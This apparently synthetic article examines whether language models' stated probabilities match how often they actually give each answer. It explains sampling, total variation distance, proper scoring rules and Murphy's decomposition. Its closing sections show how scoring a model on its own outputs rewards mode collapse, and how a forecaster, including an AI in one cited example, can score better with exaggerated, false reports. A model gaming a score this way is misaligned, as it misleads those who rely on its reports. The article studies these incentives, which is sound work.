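# Do language models know how often they say things? Proper scoring rules as a test of self-assigned sampling weights

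## Stated weights and output frequencies

A language model is a program that continues text, and it may reply differently each time it is given the same prompt. Over many runs, each possible answer appears in some share of the replies. A user can also ask the model to list several candidate answers with a probability for each. Experiments can test whether these stated probabilities match the shares, using tools that come largely from the study of human forecasting.

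*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two kinds of number with jokes about coffee. The paper introduces a prompting method, verbalized sampling, that asks a model for several responses in one reply, each with a probability. In the illustration, five separate requests for a coffee joke all return the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. A single request for five jokes with probabilities returns five different jokes, none of them the mugging joke. The model assigns a probability of 0.15 to a joke about a latte in therapy, 0.12 to one about espresso, and 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06 to the remaining three.

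Suppose someone now sends the plain request to that model 200 times. Read as a forecast, the list implies about 30 latte jokes, 24 espresso jokes and 40 of the other three together, which leaves 106 replies for jokes it omits. Those could include the mugging joke, so the list and the five runs do not strictly contradict each other. But even if the mugging joke made up all 106, five runs would all produce it only about 4% of the time (0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04), and it would be odd for a forecast that lists five jokes to omit the most common one.

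Five replies in an illustration are weak evidence. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reports a larger sample for jokes in general. Of the 1,008 jokes it collected from ChatGPT, 25 distinct jokes accounted for 917.

A *stated weight* is the probability a model writes beside a candidate output. An *output frequency* is the share of repeated, independent runs with the same prompt and settings in which the model gives a certain output.

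### Why the same prompt gives different replies

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with score $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the probabilities more even or less so. A random draw then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation starts again from the longer text.

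Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

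The scores are the same in every column. At temperature 1, a random number between 0 and 1 selects the lookup if it falls below 0.637, the escalation if it falls between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. Doubling the temperature raises the probability of a refusal from one in fifty to roughly one in thirteen. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. Each token becomes part of the text from which the next step starts, so one different draw near the beginning can lead to a different joke.

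The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. Several replies may carry the same answer ("Oak", "oak.", "An oak tree"), so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, write it as

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\ \varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ and $\varphi$ is the rule that extracts an answer from a reply. With enough runs, the output frequency of $x$ settles at $\pi(x)$.

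The extraction rule matters because counting texts and counting jokes give very different frequencies from the same data. The 1,008 ChatGPT jokes contained 348 distinct texts. Stripping stray line breaks and openers such as "How about this one" left 128, and many of those were still slight rewordings of one another.

Output frequencies also depend on the wording of the prompt. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a hypothetical medical prompt that gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. An equivalent wording gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total probability for "urgent" stays at 0.60. Real rewordings can change the total as well, so an output frequency applies only to the exact prompt used.

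Settings are harder to hold fixed than prompts. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, describes 1,000 runs at temperature 0 of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, which yielded 80 different replies. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies differed because of server load. A busier server handles more requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Once the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

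The same numerical drift affects runs at higher temperatures. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Sometimes the tester cannot choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting and two related ones. The tester can then measure such a model's output frequencies only under its provider's settings.

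The frequencies are often very lopsided, a pattern researchers call *mode collapse*. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 one-word requests to 105 models, in most cases eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1.0. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When the models were told only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Of the 122 words the models gave, it ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text, so the models are not just reproducing word frequencies.

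Those shares pool many models, but a single model can be just as extreme: Claude Fable 5 named mango as its fruit eight times out of eight. (Eight runs is not many. A model that says mango 70% of the time would still manage eight in a row about once in seventeen attempts.)

### Where a stated weight comes from

When a model writes "0.15" beside a joke, it samples the digits the same way it sampled the joke, by scoring the possible next tokens and drawing one at random according to those scores. A second run of the same list prompt may therefore give the joke a different stated weight, or leave it out.

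The model cannot simply look up the latte joke's output frequency. The program computes next-token probabilities at every step, but only the chosen token enters the text, and no single table of those probabilities contains the right number. The output frequency is the product of the probabilities of all the joke's tokens, summed over its variant wordings, given a plain request for one joke. While the model is writing its list, it is processing a different prompt. It does keep internal results from earlier tokens, and training might conceivably teach it to turn those, or something else it has learned, into accurate numbers, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

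Items in a list also depend on one another. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) distinguishes independent draws from a fixed prompt from draws that a model writes in sequence within one reply, each conditioned on the earlier ones. A model that has just written the mugging joke is unlikely to write it again as item two, even if it would often open a fresh reply with that joke, so only independent draws measure output frequency.

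Dixon treats the number a model prints and the probability computed from its tokens as separate measurements that may differ. The printed number may reflect rounding, or a habit of answering in the format the prompt requests. There are signs of this in a related task, where models state how confident they are in an answer and the numbers cluster in ways that real frequencies would not. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most stated confidences fall between 80% and 100% and that most are multiples of 5, as summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026).

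A model can be much better at stating a probability distribution than at sampling from it. Arabi and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could correctly state the family and parameters of a distribution at least 90% of the time for five common families. Yet when told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked to toss it, the same model assigned heads a probability of 0.678.

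### Calibration, and a measure of distance

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is reporting a *subjective probability*, a degree of belief expressed as a number. Getting people to state such numbers is called *elicitation*. A single day's weather can't show that 70% was the right figure, but a long record of forecasts can. The forecaster is *calibrated* if it rained on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. Most people without training are not calibrated. They are usually overconfident, and say 90% about answers that turn out to be right perhaps 70% of the time.

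A language model allows something the weather does not, which is a rerun. The tester can send one prompt 200 times and compare the frequencies with the stated weights directly. Take an invented prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | Stated weight | Output frequency | Difference | Runs implied by the weight, of 200 | Actual runs, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 100 | 160 |
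| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 40 | 10 |

The standard summary of such a mismatch is the *total variation distance*, or TV. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

which here gives ½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.3. The half is there because every surplus on one answer is a shortfall on others, and the plain sum counts both. TV runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no outcomes. In the example, 60 of the 200 runs, or 30%, would have to change their answer before the frequencies matched the weights. TV is also the largest disagreement the two distributions can have about any set of outcomes: the weights give "B or C" a probability of 0.5, and the runs give it 0.2. Conventions differ, and Renda and colleagues leave out the half, so on their scale the same mismatch would come to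 0.6.

Even a model whose stated weights are perfect will usually have a measured TV above zero, because a finite number of runs rarely reproduces a distribution exactly. If the true frequencies were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average TV would be about 0.04 with 200 runs and about 0.19 with eight. So a TV of 0.3 from 200 runs is a real mismatch, but the same TV from eight runs could be luck. Arabi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the TV that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The experiments in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) mostly used 200 calls per condition at temperature 1.0. That many calls keeps the noise small when there are only a few possible answers.

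### What people do with the weights

Measuring how often a model gives each answer takes hundreds of calls, while asking it to list the weights takes one. If the stated weights matched the measured frequencies, one call would be enough to learn how a model tends to answer. People already use stated weights, though, and some uses don't require them to match the frequencies.

One use of stated weights is to get more varied output. Zhang and colleagues simulate conversations in which one party tries to persuade another to donate to charity. At each turn, the model playing the potential donor writes several candidate replies with probabilities, and in one version of the method the program picks among them at random, using those probabilities as weights. With the weights in the table above, this method would produce C one time in five, while plain requests produce it one time in twenty. The mismatch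 is useful here, because weights that matched a collapsed model's output frequencies would bring back the mugging joke.

A mismatch between stated weights and output frequencies matters more in simulated surveys. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for 1,000 respondents can ask it once for the distribution of opinion, or ask it 1,000 times for one respondent's answer. If A, B and C are opinions, the first method gives 200 respondents who hold opinion C and the second gives 50. At least one of these figures must be wrong about real people, and both could be wrong even if they matched.

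Some readers want to know how uncertain a model is. Someone who sees 0.5 beside answer A may well take it as the chance that A is correct, which is different from how often the model would say A. In Dixon's experiments on text about financial markets, probabilities derived from the model's language estimated the underlying state better than the confidence figures the model printed.

A stated weight might describe the model's own output frequency, a distribution given in the prompt or found in the world, a frequency in training text, or the chance that an answer is correct. The number alone does not show which. *Hearsay or Fact?* points out that the calibration check in the appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* compares weights with how often answers occur in a body of text. The coffee list could therefore be a poor account of the model's own replies and still achieve its designers' aim of recovering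 the variety the model learned before later training narrowed it.

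## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

Total variation distance compares stated weights with a full set of output frequencies. A weather forecaster never sees such a set, because each day happens only once. Meteorologists therefore needed a way to grade a probability against a single outcome. A *scoring rule* does this by assigning a number to the reported probabilities and the outcome that occurred. Some authors treat the number as a reward, but most recent ones treat it as a loss, so lower is better.

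### From the Weather Bureau to a general theory

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau warned that forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system" by issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of the one they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score meant to remove this temptation. The score is the sum, over all weather categories, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the rest. This loss ranges from 0 for a forecast that was certain and right to 2 for one that was certain and wrong.

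In Brier's example, ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain have an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best to state a 30% chance of rain every time, for an average score of 0.42.

Two years later the statistician I. J. Good proposed a different rule, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. In 1956 John McCarthy asked which rules would work in general. McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem in a letter to Martin Shubik. Someone pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and wants a payment rule under which he will report what he really believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition such a rule must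 meet. McCarthy gave the general result without a proof. The mathematician Gleason found an error in the case of two kinds of weather, and Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971.

A forecaster should give the same probabilities under any proper scoring rule. Bröcker (2008) explains in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that Leonard Savage, in a 1971 paper, followed Bruno de Finetti in using this fact to define subjective probability without appealing to observed frequencies. Most people now cite the version of the theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published in a journal in 2007), which covers continuous quantities such as temperature as well as lists of categories.

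### What makes a rule proper

Let $q_i$ be the probability that a forecaster gives to outcome $i$ in private, $p_i$ the probability the forecaster reports, and $S(p,i)$ the loss when $i$ occurs. The forecaster's expected loss is

$$S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i).$$

The rule is *proper* if an honest report does at least as well as any other, so that $S(q,q)\le S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$. It is *strictly proper* if every dishonest report does worse. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, and it doesn't reward honesty.

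The definition assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average loss, though a risk-averse person may not, and that the report does not affect the outcome.

Take a forecaster who believes that rain has probability $q$ and reports $p$. With two categories, Brier's sum counts the same squared difference twice, so the usual binary version keeps one copy: the loss is $(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $p^2$ if it doesn't. The expected loss and its derivative are

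$$L(p)=q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2,\qquad L'(p)=-2q(1-p)+2(1-q)p=2(p-q).$$

The derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the only minimum is at $p=q$. That proves the binary Brier score strictly proper. Multiplying out also gives

$$L(p)=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is the variance of the outcome plus the squared error of the report. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, derives the same split for squared error in general.

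The Brier rule rewards honest forecasts because it squares the error. If the loss were the plain difference, $1-p$ if it rains and $p$ if it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is $q$ and reports $p$ would expect to lose $q+(1-2q)p$. This is a straight line in $p$, so its lowest point is at one end. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Anyone above 50% would minimize their expected loss by reporting 1, and anyone below by reporting 0. Under the Brier rule, the same 70% forecaster expects to lose 0.21 by being honest and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

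Gneiting and Raftery point to a probability score that Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed for weather forecasts in 1999, which resembles the linear rule and is also improper. A tester of language models could likewise end up using an improper score by measuring total variation distance one run at a time. The distance between a set of weights and a single run that returned answer $i$ is $1-p_i$, which is the linear loss. Averaging it over single runs would therefore give the best score to weights that put everything on the most common answer. The tester can avoid this problem by first pooling the runs into frequencies and then computing one distance.

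### Rules for several outcomes

The table shows the three most common strictly proper rules. In it, $\lVert p\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector $p$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $j$ is the outcome that occurred and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Loss when $i$ occurs | Expected loss of an honest report | Extra expected loss from reporting $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $\sum_j(p_j-\delta_{ij})^2$ | $1-\sum_j q_j^2$ | $\sum_j(p_j-q_j)^2$ |
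| Logarithmic | $-\ln p_i$ | $-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j$ | $\sum_j q_j\ln(q_j/p_j)$ |
| Spherical | $1-p_i/\lVert p\rVert$ | $1-\lVert q\rVert$ | $\lVert q\rVert-\sum_j p_jq_j/\lVert p\rVert$ |

A rule is strictly proper if its last column is zero for $p=q$ and positive for everything else. For Brier this is obvious, since the column is a sum of squares. For the spherical rule, the subtracted term equals $\lVert q\rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when they point the same way, and two lists of probabilities that point the same way and both add up to 1 are identical. The logarithmic rule needs the fact that $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. This gives

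$$\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}\;\le\;\sum_j q_j\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}-1\right)\le 0,$$

and flipping the sign gives the column in the table.

The last step for the logarithmic rule works only if the reported weights add up to no more than 1. Otherwise a reporter could give every answer a weight of 1 and never be penalized. The five weights in the coffee list add up to 0.47, so a tester who wanted to score it as a complete forecast would have to assign the other 0.53 to something, such as "any other joke".

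The logarithmic rule depends only on the weight given to the answer that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule of this kind, apart from rescaled versions of itself (Border states this but leaves the proof as an exercise). The Brier score also depends on how the reporter divided the remaining weight among the other answers. If A occurs, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on A, B and C give a Brier loss of 0.38, while weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.50. The logarithmic loss is 0.693 in both cases.

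Some familiar scores are proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one score, for example, measures how often the outcome with the highest stated probability occurs. In the invented A/B/C example, A has the highest stated weight and is also the most common output, so the stated weights score 0.8, the same as a perfect report would. A test based on this score could not detect that the stated weight for A is 0.30 too low.

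### Every proper rule comes from a curve

McCarthy's general result, which Savage developed further, explains where all these rules come from. The two-outcome case is easiest to picture, as a graph of expected loss against the true probability $q$.

For a fixed report $p$, the expected loss, $q\,S(p,1)+(1-q)\,S(p,0)$, is a straight line in $q$. It runs from $S(p,0)$ at $q=0$, where the event is impossible, to $S(p,1)$ at $q=1$, where it is certain. Each report has its own line, and the best report at any given $q$ is the one whose line is lowest there. These lowest points form a curve, $H(q)$. Because the curve is the minimum of many straight lines, it is *concave*, meaning that it arches upwards like a hill. If the rule is proper, the line for report $p$ meets the curve at $q=p$ and never goes below it, so the line is tangent to the curve at that point.

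The construction also works backwards. Draw any concave curve between 0 and 1. To score a report $p$, draw the tangent at $p$ and read its height at the right-hand edge if the event happens, or at the left-hand edge if it doesn't. In symbols,

$$S(p,1)=H(p)+(1-p)H'(p),\qquad S(p,0)=H(p)-p\,H'(p).$$

A tangent to a concave curve never goes below it, so no report can do better at $q$ than the honest one, whose tangent touches the curve there. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

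For example, if $H(p)=p(1-p)$, the slope is $1-2p$ and the two formulas simplify to $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, the binary Brier score. The same steps with $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ give the logarithmic rule. The linear rule fails because its lines all cross at one point, where the probability and the expected loss are both 0.5. Their lower boundary is tent-shaped, and only the lines for $p=0$ and $p=1$ lie along its sides.

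With more than two outcomes, a tangent plane replaces the tangent line:

$$S(p,i)=H(p)+\nabla H(p)\cdot(e_i-p),$$

where $e_i$ is the report that puts everything on outcome $i$. If the curve has a corner, any line or plane that touches it there without cutting below will do. Gneiting and Raftery prove the result for a very broad class of forecasts. They work with rewards, so their curves are convex, and their tangents lie underneath.

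Ordinary decisions produce curves of this kind. Suppose a business must choose an action before it knows whether it will rain. The expected loss from each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability of rain, and the lowest expected loss the business can achieve at any probability is given by the lowest line at that point. McCarthy (1956) also asked how to make the weatherman put as much effort into finding out about the weather as the owner would. His answer was to sell the weatherman the business, with a fair side bet on the weather.

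### The two parts of an expected loss

The height of the curve at $q$ is the loss that remains when the report is perfect. It depends only on how spread out the outcomes are, and statisticians call it the *entropy* of the rule. The gap at $q$ between the curve and the tangent for report $p$ is the extra loss that comes from the error in the report, or *divergence*. So for any proper rule

$$S(p,q)=H(q)+d(p,q).$$

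The table of rules lists these in its last two columns. For the logarithmic rule, they are Shannon's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both standard in information theory.

The invented A/B/C prompt shows the split in numbers. Here $p$ is the set of stated weights, and the output frequencies play the part of $q$:

| Answer | Stated weight | Output frequency | Brier loss if it occurs | Logarithmic loss if it occurs |
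|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.204 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1.609 |
| Average over runs | | | 0.470 | 0.816 |

A perfect report would still have an average Brier loss of $1-(0.8^2+0.15^2+0.05^2)=0.335$, because the outputs vary from run to run. The remaining $0.3^2+0.15^2+0.15^2=0.135$ comes from the error in the weights. The logarithmic loss splits into 0.613 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the variation in the outputs and 0.203 nats from the error in the weights. The spherical loss of 0.262 splits the same way, into 0.185 and 0.077.

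Comparing totals across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose a second prompt has three equally common answers and the model gives each a weight of one third. Its average Brier loss is 0.667, worse than the 0.470 above, though its weights are perfect. A model that always says mango, and gives mango a weight of 1, has a loss of 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn about this problem in weather forecasting, where some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Meteorologists often adjust for this with a *skill score*, which rescales the average loss so that a reference forecast gets 0 and an ideal one gets 1. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier score the gain from hedging vanishes as the number of forecasts grows. For self-reports, it is better to look at the divergence by itself.

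Unlike a distance, a divergence can depend on the order of the two distributions. Swapping the weights and frequencies in the example would raise the logarithmic divergence from 0.203 to 0.250, though the Brier divergence would stay at 0.135. Waghmare and Ziegel note that total variation, which is a distance, is not the divergence of any proper rule.

### Small weights, and zero

Any strictly proper rule gives first place to the perfect report. The rules can disagree about the order of the others, even with unlimited data, and they disagree most about rare outcomes. Suppose the output frequencies are still 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model states the right weight for B but too little for C, with the difference added to A. The extra expected loss is then:

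| Weight stated for C | Brier | Spherical | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.041 |
| 0.001 | 0.0048 | 0.0015 | 0.148 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0016 | infinite |

Giving C a probability of zero is a trivial error under the Brier rule, about 0.005 compared with 0.135 for the original weights. Under the logarithmic rule it is the worst possible error, because a single appearance of C makes the average loss infinite, and C is almost certain to appear at least once in 200 runs.

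Neither treatment is wrong in itself. The difference between 0.05 and 0.001 matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model will produce a rare but harmful reply, and it barely changes the Brier score. But models round their weights and omit answers from their lists, and an omission may not mean a probability of exactly zero. A tester who uses the logarithmic rule must replace zeros with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result. If C has a weight of zero, lowering the replacement from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about 0.115 nats to the average loss, which is more than half of the total error in the original example.

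### Murphy's decomposition

In weather forecasting, nobody knows $q$ for a particular day, so nobody can compute that day's divergence. Forecasters instead keep archives and group the days that had the same forecast. Brier's paper does this for 85 rain forecasts. When the stated probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Murphy (in another paper from 1973) showed how to split the Brier score of a whole archive. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes it as

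$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\bar o_k-P_k\right)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\bar o_k-\bar o\right)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where the forecaster stated probability $P_k$ on $n_k$ of the $N$ days, it rained on a share $\bar o_k$ of those days, and it rained on a share $\bar o$ of all days. (The notation is slightly condensed.) *Reliability* is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, so confusingly a low value is good. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. *Uncertainty* depends only on the climate.

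In an invented example of 100 days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 40 days, and it rains on 28 of them. On the other 60 days the forecast is 20%, and it rains on 6. The forecasts are 10 percentage points too high in both groups, so reliability is 0.010. It rains on 34% of all days, which gives an uncertainty of 0.2244, and resolution is 0.0864. The Brier score is therefore 0.010 − 0.0864 + 0.2244 = 0.148.

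Siegert reaches the same numbers without the formula. Replacing each forecast with the frequency that followed it (70% instead of 80%, and 10% instead of 20%) improves the score from 0.148 to 0.138, and this improvement of 0.010 is the reliability term. Someone who stated 34% every day would score 0.2244, and the resolution is the difference between that score and 0.138. That person would have perfect reliability but zero resolution, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about a particular day. Bröcker proves that the same three-way split exists for every strictly proper rule and any finite number of outcomes, with reliability as the average divergence between the forecasts and the frequencies that go with them.

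This grouping can hide errors. Suppose a model gives an answer a weight of 0.5 on two prompts, but the answer's output frequency is 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. An archive that pools the two prompts shows a 50% forecast that came true 50% of the time, so neither error of 0.4 is visible.

### What rerunning a model makes possible

The tester doesn't need to pool prompts with a language model, because rerunning a single prompt gives its output frequencies. Elicitation theory treats $q$ as a private belief that the scoring rule gives a forecaster reason to report, whereas in a test of self-reports $q$ is an observable fact about the model. If nobody trains or rewards the model according to its score, the score gives it no incentive and only measures the error.

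Siegert's method of comparing scores applies directly to a model's stated weights. The test scores those weights against 200 runs of the prompt, scores the measured frequencies against the same runs as if the model had reported them, and subtracts the second score from the first. Under the Brier rule, the result is the sum of squared differences between the weights and the frequencies.

This estimate comes out slightly too high on average, because the measured frequencies have the benefit of fitting the very runs that grade them. Weather archives have the same problem: *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that the usual calculation is too optimistic about the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration. For independent runs and the Brier rule, the excess is the entropy divided by the number of runs. In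 the A/B/C example that is 0.335/200, or about 0.002, on top of the true 0.135. With eight runs it is 0.042. A tester with $n$ runs and measured frequencies $\hat q_j$ can remove this bias exactly:

$$\hat d=\sum_j(p_j-\hat q_j)^2-\frac{1-\sum_j\hat q_j^2}{n-1}.$$

The correction does not reduce random error. With 200 runs, the estimate for this prompt would typically be off by about 0.025, which is small enough to show clearly that the weights are wrong. With eight runs, it would typically be off by about 0.13, nearly as much as the quantity being estimated.

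## When the reporter also controls the outcome

A weather forecaster can't influence whether it rains. McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*), where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Scoring a language model on its own outputs breaks this condition, because the same model produces both the forecast and the event.

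Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt. If it gives each answer in half of its runs and states weights of 0.5 and 0.5, its expected Brier loss is $1-(0.5^2+0.5^2)=0.5$. If it always gives the first answer and states a weight of 1 for it, its loss is 0. Both self-reports are accurate, but the model with only one answer gets the better score. Training a model on this score would therefore reward mode collapse.

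Every strictly proper rule has the same problem. The expected loss of an honest report is the entropy $H(q)$, a concave function of the output frequencies. Any set of frequencies is a weighted average of certainties, so concavity gives

$$H(q)\ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,H(e_i),$$

where $e_i$ puts everything on output $i$. The right-hand side is an average, so at least one of these certainties has a loss no higher than $H(q)$. If the rule is strictly proper and the model gives more than one answer, the inequality is strict, and always giving some single answer does better. Dishonesty can't improve on this, since a false report adds a divergence to the entropy.

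Lowering the temperature is enough to improve the score. For Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-service model, a perfect self-report would have a Brier loss of 0.68 at temperature 2, 0.53 at temperature 1 and 0.24 at temperature 0.5.

*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) works out the same incentive for crowdsourcing workers. A worker states the probability that she will take a photograph by day or by night tomorrow, and receives a spherical score of up to 5 as a bonus. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. In those conditions, working by day is worth 10, 5 and 0 to her, and working by night is worth 0, 5 and 8. If she plans to toss a coin on a cloudy day, she declares an 80% chance of daytime and expects 12.92 in total. But that declaration makes the daytime bonus 4.85 and the night bonus 1.21, so she can raise her expected total to 13.29 by always working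 by day when it is cloudy. Declaring 90% to match that plan would raise it to 13.33.

Oka and colleagues prove that the best declaration is guaranteed to match the worker's behavior only if the rule is strictly proper. Her report stays honest, but she changes her behavior to suit the score, and how much depends on the stakes. She still works at night when it rains, because that is worth 8 to her. If the maximum bonus were above about 8.5, she would do best to work by day whatever the weather and declare 100%.

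A language model's other training could counteract collapse in the same way if it rewarded varied answers strongly enough. McCarthy conjectured that selling the business, as in the weatherman's case, is the only way to fully motivate a contractor who controls the whole result. A score for accuracy alone leaves out anything else the user wanted from the answers, such as variety.

### When the report moves the outcome

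The worker decides what she will do, so she can always make her report come true. Some forecasters can influence the outcome only through the report itself, and then the report with the best expected score is usually false. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which affect inflation by affecting what consumers do. Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. A model's list of jokes can likewise affect which joke it tells if the list is still in the conversation when the user asks for a single joke, because the model computes its reply from text that includes the list.

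*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models a forecast's influence on the outcome with a function $f$, where $f(p)$ is the distribution of the outcome if the forecaster reports $p$. A report is a *fixed point* if $f(p)=p$, meaning that it is accurate once it has had its effect. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The expected binary Brier loss is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. Among these honest reports, the two extremes therefore score equally well and better than the middle one, although a run is unlikely under one extreme and likely under the other.

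A false report often scores better than any fixed point. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 70%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance by $\alpha$ points. The binary Brier loss is still the variance plus the squared error, now with $f(p)$ as the true probability:

$$L(p)=f(p)\,\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)+\bigl(p-f(p)\bigr)^2.$$

The best report then depends on $\alpha$:

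| Influence $\alpha$ | Best-scoring report | Actual probability | Error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

An honest report has a loss of 0.210 in every row. A slight exaggeration adds almost no error, because the error is squared, but it reduces the variance roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. So some exaggeration lowers the loss whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, unless the fixed point is exactly 50%. With $\alpha=0.4$, the forecaster minimizes its loss by reporting 100%, and the event then happens 82% of the time.

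Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal case. For any sufficiently smooth strictly proper rule, if nature draws $f$ at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a best-scoring report is also a fixed point. (The result covers reports that give every outcome some probability.) They also limit how wrong the best report can be. For the Brier rule,

$$\lVert p-f(p)\rVert\ \le\ L_f\,\lVert p-u\rVert,$$

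where $u$ gives all outcomes equal probability and $L_f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two reports. In the table, the error equals this limit until the report reaches 100%. With $\alpha=0.25$, for instance, the report of 0.80 is 0.30 above one half, and the error is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075.

The same paper simulates five-outcome predictions with randomly generated linear functions. Over 948 completed runs, the distance between the best report and the actual distribution averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. These toy worlds provide little evidence about how strongly a language model's report would affect its outputs, but the errors in them are large enough to matter.

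### Changing the rule, or adding an audit

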